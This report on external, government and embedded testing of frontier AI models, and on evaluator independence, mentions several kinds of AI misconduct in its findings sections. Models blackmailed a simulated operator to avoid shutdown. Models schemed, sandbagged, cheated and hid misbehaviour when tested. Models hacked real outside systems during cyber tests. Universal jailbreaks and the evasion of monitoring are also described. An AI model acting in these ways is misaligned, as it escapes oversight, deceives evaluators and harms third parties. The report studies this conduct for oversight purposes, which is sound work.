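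Within months, METR was running out of sufficiently hard tasks. In June 2026 it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR acknowledged in its summary that the tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability. But the model made mistakes that a good researcher would avoid, such as focusing on the wrong measures of success in an open-ended project. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

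In the next tests, METR relied more on information from the developer. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, drew mainly on Anthropic's results from 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR ran only a few supplementary tests itself. The interview and questionnaire could cover things that no task measures, such as how Anthropic controls the model. But METR could not repeat 212 benchmarks in its ten business days of access, so it could easily have missed an error in Anthropic's figures.

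METR again had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later. It used five tasks to examine whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its public safety report for the model, says that external testing "produced findings consistent with" the company's view that the model was far from replacing its researchers. METR had stated that its work was not meant to check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The two statements are compatible, but a reader of the system card could easily mistake METR's limited test for independent certification of the model.

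METR found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1, an earlier Claude model, at tasks whose results are easy to check. It thought full automation of AI research was unlikely, but was uncertain. In its summary, METR refers readers to a later, broader assessment, for which it had far more internal information. Company staff have a better chance of answering such questions than an outside team with API access for ten days.

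### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In the early summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. The models were already public, so this was external testing but not pre-deployment testing. Each company used the other's API, and both relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that the tests could measure the models themselves.

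Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in simulated situations and compared them with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more worrying, because they often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. All the models except o3 showed some *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with the user. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down.

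OpenAI tested the two Claude models and compared them with its own. The Claude models were good at following the developer's instructions over conflicting user requests. They were more vulnerable to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On difficult factual questions without web access, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more false statements. Tests of whether the models would deceive or scheme produced mixed results for both companies' models.

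The results don't provide a fair ranking, because each company had developed its tests while working on its own models and may have trained away some of the faults those tests detect. The exchange was useful for the same reason, since an unfamiliar test is more likely to reveal a fault that the developer has missed. However, OpenAI released GPT-5 before the reports appeared, so neither report covered OpenAI's newest model.

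That summer, amid commercial rivalry between the companies, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. Researchers at both companies wanted to repeat the exercise regularly, but it is unclear whether the companies have done so. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people have tried private evidence-sharing programmes between labs and found them very difficult in practice. She adds that competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly from what the companies publish.

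The companies could avoid some of the first exercise's limits by repeating it with unreleased models and agreeing in advance to publish the results. But labs are especially reluctant to show unreleased models to competitors. An organisation both companies trust could instead run each company's tests on the other's model and return only the results.

### Short tests and models that recognise them

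Ten business days is enough to find some faults, but not to build new tasks when the old ones are too easy. The obvious remedy is more time, but until companies allow it, evaluators can prepare tasks before access begins, ask for early versions and use what they know from previous models. METR's six-month projection was another partial remedy, because a conclusion about the next six months of development doesn't go out of date when the next model appears, although it works less well if progress suddenly speeds up.

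*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use and behave differently, and more time for testing would not solve it. Apollo Research (2026) points out that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless until its release. Even an honest model might be more careful in a test than in ordinary work, which would make the result misleading.

Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for one form of this problem, *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It put the model in a situation where the model understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% of samples without the threat. The correct answers were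 reassuring, but the model's suspicion made it harder to know whether it would behave the same way outside a test.

In early 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's admission that the model could often distinguish tests from real use even when it didn't say so. Training a model to stop making such remarks could therefore make its awareness harder to detect, and a tester who counts only the remarks would wrongly conclude that awareness had fallen.

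Evaluators can respond by making tests more like ordinary work, by comparing behaviour in pairs of situations that differ in only one respect, or by examining the model's internal activity, for which Apollo wants deeper access. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI avoids training its models on their written reasoning, since that training could teach them to hide their intentions. METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI could detect more serious problems. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would have to consider whether the model was safer or better at avoiding detection. METR says a traditional pre-deployment test can't settle this without deep access to the company's internal systems.

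### Do companies act on the findings?

In May 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice, continued training the model and released a later version. Supporters of outside testing hope for this kind of result, but Anthropic had also noticed on its own that early versions followed harmful instructions too readily, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo.

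The broadest study of the question is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 1,120 separate findings about leading models. They classified 211 of these findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

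The team then looked for a public response to each of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if the company described a specific, proportionate measure, such as a change to the model or a new restriction, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The team found no such response to 154 of the findings, or 86%. It also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

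The 86% of risks with no documented response would include any that a company fixed quietly or without crediting the tester, so companies didn't necessarily ignore them all. The study also covers much more than pre-deployment tests, so it can't show how often companies act on warnings from testers they have invited. It does show that the public usually can't tell whether a finding made any difference. Companies could change this with little effort by publishing each finding and the action they took on it, as OpenAI did for the recommendations on gpt-oss.

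Casper and colleagues compare AI testing with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal procedures for responding to findings, correcting faults and checking the corrections would make companies' responses more consistent. For AI, checking a correction could mean that the original tester repeats the test after the fix.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that evaluations produce useful results now that leading companies have promised to let evaluators examine their operations. METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows why access isn't enough. METR could ask OpenAI how it had trained the model, but the answers were unverified. They would have been stronger evidence if METR had checked them against training records, and stronger still if other researchers could have examined those checks.

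Cotra thinks evaluators should focus on producing new evidence, because companies' claims about keeping AI under control are currently too vague to verify. Evaluators should then publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other labs can copy methods that work, scientists outside the industry can question the conclusions, and everyone can judge whether an evaluator is competent or too friendly to the company. Complete openness isn't realistic. For example, when METR reported on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it described its methods but withheld its prompts and code.

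Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with past negotiations said that what companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Removing only trade secrets could therefore still remove the evidence behind an important conclusion.

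### When a test reaches the real world

Testing can also cause harm. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

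Anthropic attributed these incidents partly to the faulty set-up and partly to the models, which it judged had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. The models treated a real environment as a test and took risks that might have been acceptable in a simulation. This is the reverse of evaluators' usual worry, that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

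Other developers had similar failures. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Apollo argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their reinforcement learning after the recent incidents to improve safety. Most of the findings in the Belfer Center's study received a less visible response.

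The incidents are a good reason to adopt shared standards for test environments. Dangerous tests could run on isolated networks by default. A person would check the isolation before the model starts, and a separate system would be able to stop the model. Telling the model that it is in a simulation can't replace these precautions. Testers would also need a plan for warning the owner of any outside system that a model enters, and an agreement on whether the developer or the evaluator pays for any damage.

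Labs could share most of this without giving up much commercial advantage, because a secure test environment doesn't reveal how a company trained its model. Small evaluators would gain the most, since they may not have their own security teams. But as with a shared classifier, a flaw in shared software would affect everyone who used it. Outside security specialists would have to inspect the software regularly, and each tester would need to check its own installation.

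## Testing by governments before release

Government institutes run many of the same tests as METR and Apollo Research, sometimes on the same unreleased models. They can also use classified information and test models that rival companies would not show each other. However, an institute may have to keep its findings secret, politicians can interfere with its work, and it usually has no power to stop a release.

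### What a government tester can offer

Government testers can use classified intelligence to ask a model about specific threats, such as the step at which a real weapons programme failed. But publishing the results could reveal what officials know, so other labs may never be able to use them.

A government institute that tests every company's models can give rival models the same tasks under the same conditions before any of them is public. If one jailbreak works on three companies' models, the institute may be the only organisation able to notice. Taxpayers fund the institute, so it doesn't need to please the companies to keep its funding, although it still depends on them for access to their models unless a law requires them to provide it.

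### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. But they didn't include the other leading companies, and they didn't provide for public reporting of the results, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

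That autumn the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The American team gave both models 40 public hacking challenges. Claude solved 32.5%, compared with 35% for the best comparison model, and o1 solved 45%. The British team used a partly private set of challenges and found Claude ahead of its rivals on the easier ones, by 36% to 29%. Claude's rank therefore depended on the test, which is a good reason to have two teams. Both teams also routinely got around the safeguards in the version of Claude they tested. The institutes published these results two to four weeks after the companies released the models.

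In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." FedScoop found that the centre's main job had hardly changed. It would still test models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses and deal with the industry on the government's behalf.

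CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI) on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

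CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on advanced models that the companies hadn't released. This total seems to include tests both before and after release, and NIST gave no breakdown or results. NIST said developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but it didn't name the models or specify the safeguards. Later in 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that in May the Commerce Department had taken down a section of its website about the new agreements without explanation.

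### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave the leading role in testing to the security agencies. Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets out the following procedure:

1. Several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. They also choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
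2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on would qualify.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
4. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get the model before the public does, so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

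The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company planned to give banks access on 1 March and the public access on 1 April, the government could start testing on 30 January, 61 days before the public release.

Steps 2, 4 and 5 are voluntary, and the order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence. But the NSA can assess a model whether or not its developer takes part, and officials may share the assessment with the developer "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Keeping the questions secret prevents contamination, but a badly designed question could stay in use for years without anyone outside noticing.

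The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology wouldn't qualify. The Congressional Research Service identifies other possible gaps: a major developer could refuse to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short. It also warns that a government collection of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

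The order also calls for a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes. This is closer to the shared defences that AI companies already run. A hospital could benefit from the fixes without seeing any test results, but the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would pay for the clearinghouse.

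### A framework the public can't read

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but decided not to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be.

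People who attended briefings told journalists some of what the framework contains. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Few employees could use the model during the review, and it would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who had access. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release.

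The framework excludes open models, even though their release is irreversible, which is a reason to include them. The exclusion makes more sense if open models always trail closed ones, because the government will already have seen similar abilities in a closed model. Even then, it will not have tested what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the open model.

The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records. The government released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the pages disclosed very little. The administration later refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

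The government can also block a model by other means. In June it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and worked with the company on security before they became available again. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports this alongside the government's later, more cooperative work with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6. A company deciding whether to join a voluntary review will presumably consider what happened to Anthropic. In August a group of senators asked the administration what standards it uses to decide when a model is dangerous enough to restrict. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) requests a public answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

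### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The director of the NSA has a leading role in setting the threshold for covered models and also decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves no outsider with the expertise and authority to catch a mistake. Liu also criticises the lack of criteria for trusted partners, because without them a regional bank or water company can't tell whether it qualifies for early access, and the public can't tell whether officials are favouring particular firms.

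Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, and restrictions on their outside work mean they don't depend on AI companies for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The government uses a similar procedure for cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before an agency authorises it. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform.

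Review by these centres would be a real improvement, and it wouldn't require publishing the benchmark. But the Defense Department sponsors several of them, and the NSA is part of that department, so the assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Liu accepts that the extra review would take time and money. The centres could limit the delay by checking the benchmark and threshold once, before companies submit their models, and then re-examining only disputed decisions.

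### CAISI loses its leaders and some of its independence

In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left after a few months. The Associated Press describes Fall's departure as a resignation, while Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cites reports that the White House forced both directors out. The head of NIST has been acting director since Fall left.

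In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government implemented the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. The centre has still published other work since then, and NIST lists assessments of Chinese models, guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring *uplift*, meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. The draft is open for public comment until February 2027. Other labs can use this general guidance, but it doesn't include CAISI's findings on the newest American models.

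On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains. By October CAISI had become CAISSI. A change in who directs its staff matters more than the new name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science director, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

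In November, the Associated Press cited two anonymous former officials as saying that CAISI staff were reporting informally to the White House. Critics feared that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News.

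The critics were describing a risk, and the reported moves don't show that anyone has altered a test result. But outsiders can't check this when a centre doesn't publish its tests. The administration also hasn't explained how it will monitor the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pact with leading companies. If the president's staff direct the testers, a poor result for a company that the White House supports could be politically awkward for the people who decide whether to act on it.

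### Testing Chinese models without permission

CAISI can test a Chinese model as soon as it is available online, without an agreement with the developer. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. UK AISI reached the same conclusion using its own set of short hacking tasks, which makes the finding more reliable.

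The joint American and British test of Kimi K3 came earlier in the model's release. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes reported on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have postponed the release of the weights. It is unclear whether Moonshot cooperated, and the way it hosted the model allowed the institutes to run only some of their tests.

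One test was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, running arbitrary code, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no active defenders, so even a complete attack doesn't show that the model could break into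 a well-protected company.

The institutes switched off the American models' external safeguards for these tests, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary user might therefore get more help with hacking from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that blocked the request.

These reports are useful to defenders and to companies choosing a model, and other researchers with the weights can repeat the public tests. But every 2026 assessment of a specific model that NIST lists is of a Chinese one. CAISI's mission includes promoting American AI, which is a reason for caution about general comparisons between the two countries, even when the individual scores are sound. The reports have also become narrower. *Khanna Raises Alarm* (2026), from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, complains that CAISI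 stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

### What other labs lose when findings stay secret

Some government findings have to stay confidential because they contain attack methods, intelligence or trade secrets. Publishing every result before launch could also damage a company over a fault it was about to fix.

Much of the rest could help other labs at little risk. An institute could disclose the type of weakness, how hard it was to find and whether the developer's fix worked. A lab with a similar model would then know what to test. In June, Republican Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research, arguing that it helps companies that develop models and tests (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum or the new clearinghouse could share with labs the details that are too sensitive for the public.

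UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 shows that an institute can disclose a safety flaw without telling attackers how to exploit it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which draws on the institute's published account, reports that UK AISI's experts found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that got the model to help with every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. It worked even when the model was acting as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked. If CAISI found a similar flaw in an American model, the public might not learn about the flaw, the company's response or whether anyone outside the company had confirmed the fix.

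UK AISI is also unusually open about its own work. It disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test. It publishes software too, including optstop, which continues a test only where the results are still uncertain. This saves computing power for any group that runs large tests, including the labs.

Britain set up UK AISI as a research body, without a regulator's power to block a model. Publishing its findings partly makes up for this, because customers, journalists and other governments can put pressure on a company once they know about a problem. A tester that can't publish and has no legal power can only try to persuade the company in private.

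### Joint tests by the network of institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes ran its first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1, for its founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. In a second exercise, the institutes tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. All three models have open weights, so institutes in several countries could run them without asking a company to share a secret model across borders. But the weights were already public, so the tests came too late to influence the models' release.

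The exercises were meant to improve testing methods. The first showed that small differences in how institutes set up a test could change the result. In the second exercise, safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. A developer that tests only in English could therefore overestimate how well its model is protected in Kiswahili or Telugu. A national institute may have the language skills to correct this.

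Individual governments and companies still arrange most pre-deployment tests between themselves, because each developer decides who gets access to its models. The joint tests by Britain and the United States show that two institutes can examine the same unreleased model. Including more countries would add languages and expertise, but it would also give more people access to a model that the company wants to protect. To limit that access, the other countries could prepare the test and let one trusted institute run it.

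### The European Union's rule on outside evaluators

The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree that qualified independent evaluators, who need not work for a government, will normally test models that pose systemic risk.

A company can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is if it shows that its model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the code's risk assessment. The second is if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. Either way, it must justify the decision in its report to the European Commission's AI Office. The second exception could become common if there are too few qualified evaluators, so the rule depends partly on someone paying to train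 more.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties. Meta, for example, refused to sign and has to show in some other way that it meets them. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, demand access to it and, if the risk is serious enough, require the company to restrict or withdraw it. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which began in August 2026 under the Act's timetable, go further than anything CAISI or UK AISI can do.

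## Evaluators inside the companies, and who appoints and pays them

An evaluator who tests a model through an API can't see how the developer trained it or how the developer's staff use it. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually in its offices and on its laptops, and can examine internal models and records and talk to the people responsible for them. Charnock and colleagues compare this arrangement with those in other high-stakes industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and the supervisor of the largest American banks continuously keeps staff on the banks' premises.

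Those inspectors work for the government. An AI company invites its evaluators, decides what they can see and can end the arrangement, so the value of their reports depends heavily on the terms the two sides agree on.

The first such visits took place in 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in how the company monitors its internal AI agents. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to investigate how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face. They had planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to two more visits when questions remained. But according to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't run the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which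 were often unreliable.

### Five parts of independence

Independence has at least five parts, and an evaluator can have some without the others.

Money is the most obvious source of company influence over evaluators. METR is funded by donations, so it has no fees to lose by criticising a company, but an unpaid evaluator may still want continued access, free computing or good relations with a future employer.

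Who chooses the evaluators matters because a company that can reject individuals can keep out a spy, which is reasonable, but can also keep out someone known for awkward findings. Who chooses the questions matters even more, because an evaluator who honestly answers a narrow question chosen by the company may never look at the most dangerous part of the company's work.

Whoever controls the text of an evaluator's report decides what the public reads. Companies usually insist on removing secrets before publication, and it is hard to stop them from also removing findings that embarrass them.

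The last part is the right to state limits by telling readers what the evaluator asked for and didn't get, and what the company cut from the report. Suppose an evaluator requests ten sets of training records and receives six. Unless it can say so, readers will probably assume that it saw everything it needed, when its conclusion rests on only six sets. This right doesn't fix problems with the other parts, but it lets outsiders judge how serious those problems are.

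*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints extracts from OpenAI's older contracts with outside testers, which are a useful baseline. OpenAI offered all the testers payment that did not depend on their results, and some declined it. Testers could publish only what OpenAI had reviewed and approved. The contracts treated both the tester's own work and the contract terms as confidential, so a tester needed OpenAI's permission even to describe the restrictions it had accepted.

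### What the AI Evaluator Forum asked for

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day, and the heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI expressed support for the idea. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the conditions that would make such evaluations credible.

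The signatories ask for a ban on payments that depend on the findings, funding arrangements that would keep an evaluator in business after an unflattering report, and protection against retaliatory lawsuits. Without such funding and legal protection, an evaluator with one large donor or client could be formally independent but financially unable to risk a dispute.

Evaluators would keep full editorial control, except that a company could remove material to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The company would have a limited time to do so, because without a deadline it could delay an unwelcome report until a newer model had made it out of date.

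The signatories also want evaluators to have access to the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except for customers' sensitive data. Evaluators should be able to speak candidly with staff one to one and go to the company's board without anyone filtering what they say.

However, the letter's conditions describe what kind of organisation a company should choose. The company still makes the choice, and none of the conditions covers who approves the individual evaluators.

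The signatories cite AEF-1, the standard the Forum issued in December 2025, as an example of terms others could adopt. It defines minimum operating conditions for an evaluation, and evaluators can use it to document the conditions they worked under. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were among the first to use it. If evaluators at different companies report their terms against the same standard, readers can compare them without interpreting each contract. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so no company has to accept it. The signatories want companies and governments to standardise, codify and enforce such conditions, and say that much more work is needed.

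### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its first embedded evaluators two months later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, which have quite different jobs.

| Evaluator | Scale | What it examines | Who sets the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Apollo and OpenAI, who agreed on four claims to test |
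| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | METR, within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Transluce, within the tests and records OpenAI opens to it |
| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers with Goodfire's own software | What happens inside models during training | Mainly the needs of OpenAI's researchers |

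Apollo has the most time, about 100 person-weeks if all six people work full-time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the pilot's four subjects: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra from outside in September, it had three days. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that the model misbehaved very little, but so often suspected it was being tested that Apollo didn't treat the result as substantial evidence either way. Records of the model's ordinary work inside OpenAI could help, because no evaluator staged the situations they describe.

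METR has more freedom to choose its questions, but only about one training run. It can sample saved versions of the model, records of what the model did in training and tests, and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it goes. A run of this size is a sensible place to start, though a fault that began in an earlier stage of training might be hard to trace from these records.

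Transluce will evaluate OpenAI's tests as well as its models. A company's safety claims usually rest on its own tests, so a weak test can mislead anyone who relies on those claims. Transluce is unusually open about the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected the conclusions.

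Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but under one of these terms it can't publish results about such models. This seriously limits what the public will learn. Outsiders know least about internal models, and the Hugging Face incident showed that these models can do damage before any release. If Transluce found that an internal model regularly deceived OpenAI's researchers, its public report would have to leave that out.

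Goodfire's work is the furthest from an independent check. It will analyse models' internal activity to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values being a separate company, but if it might still sell to OpenAI later, it has a reason to stay on good terms. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as evidence that an outsider has checked them.

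### How a finding gets from the office to the public

The pilots have similar rules for publication. OpenAI receives each report in advance and can ask for redactions of confidential information. In Apollo's case, these can include the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Transluce can state publicly if OpenAI's restrictions made a meaningful difference. This is a real improvement on the 2025 contracts, which made even their terms confidential.

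The rule against removing unfavourable findings offers less protection than it seems to, because the evidence for a finding may be confidential. OpenAI could object to publishing an internal memo about a failed safety test without objecting to the finding it supports, and readers would then have to trust Apollo without seeing the evidence.

A separate rule covers what evaluators learn in conversation. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that someone switched off a safety check for a week in October. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap for itself in OpenAI's records. Otherwise it needs an *attestation*, a formal statement from OpenAI that the information is correct. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

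The rule has a fair purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a company shouldn't have to answer for office gossip. But attestation relies on the company to confirm evidence against itself. Readers also learn very little from a refusal, because OpenAI could refuse whether the claim was false, secret or embarrassing.

The rules on contact with staff could discourage people from speaking to evaluators. OpenAI keeps a list of employees whom Apollo's evaluators can talk to freely. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about a manager would therefore risk the company learning of it. People were concerned about that risk in autumn 2026, after a series of dismissals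 at OpenAI. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concluded from the dismissals that outsiders currently hear about a safety failure at an AI company only as far as the company chooses to disclose it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that agreements should expressly preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights in case the agreed channels fail.

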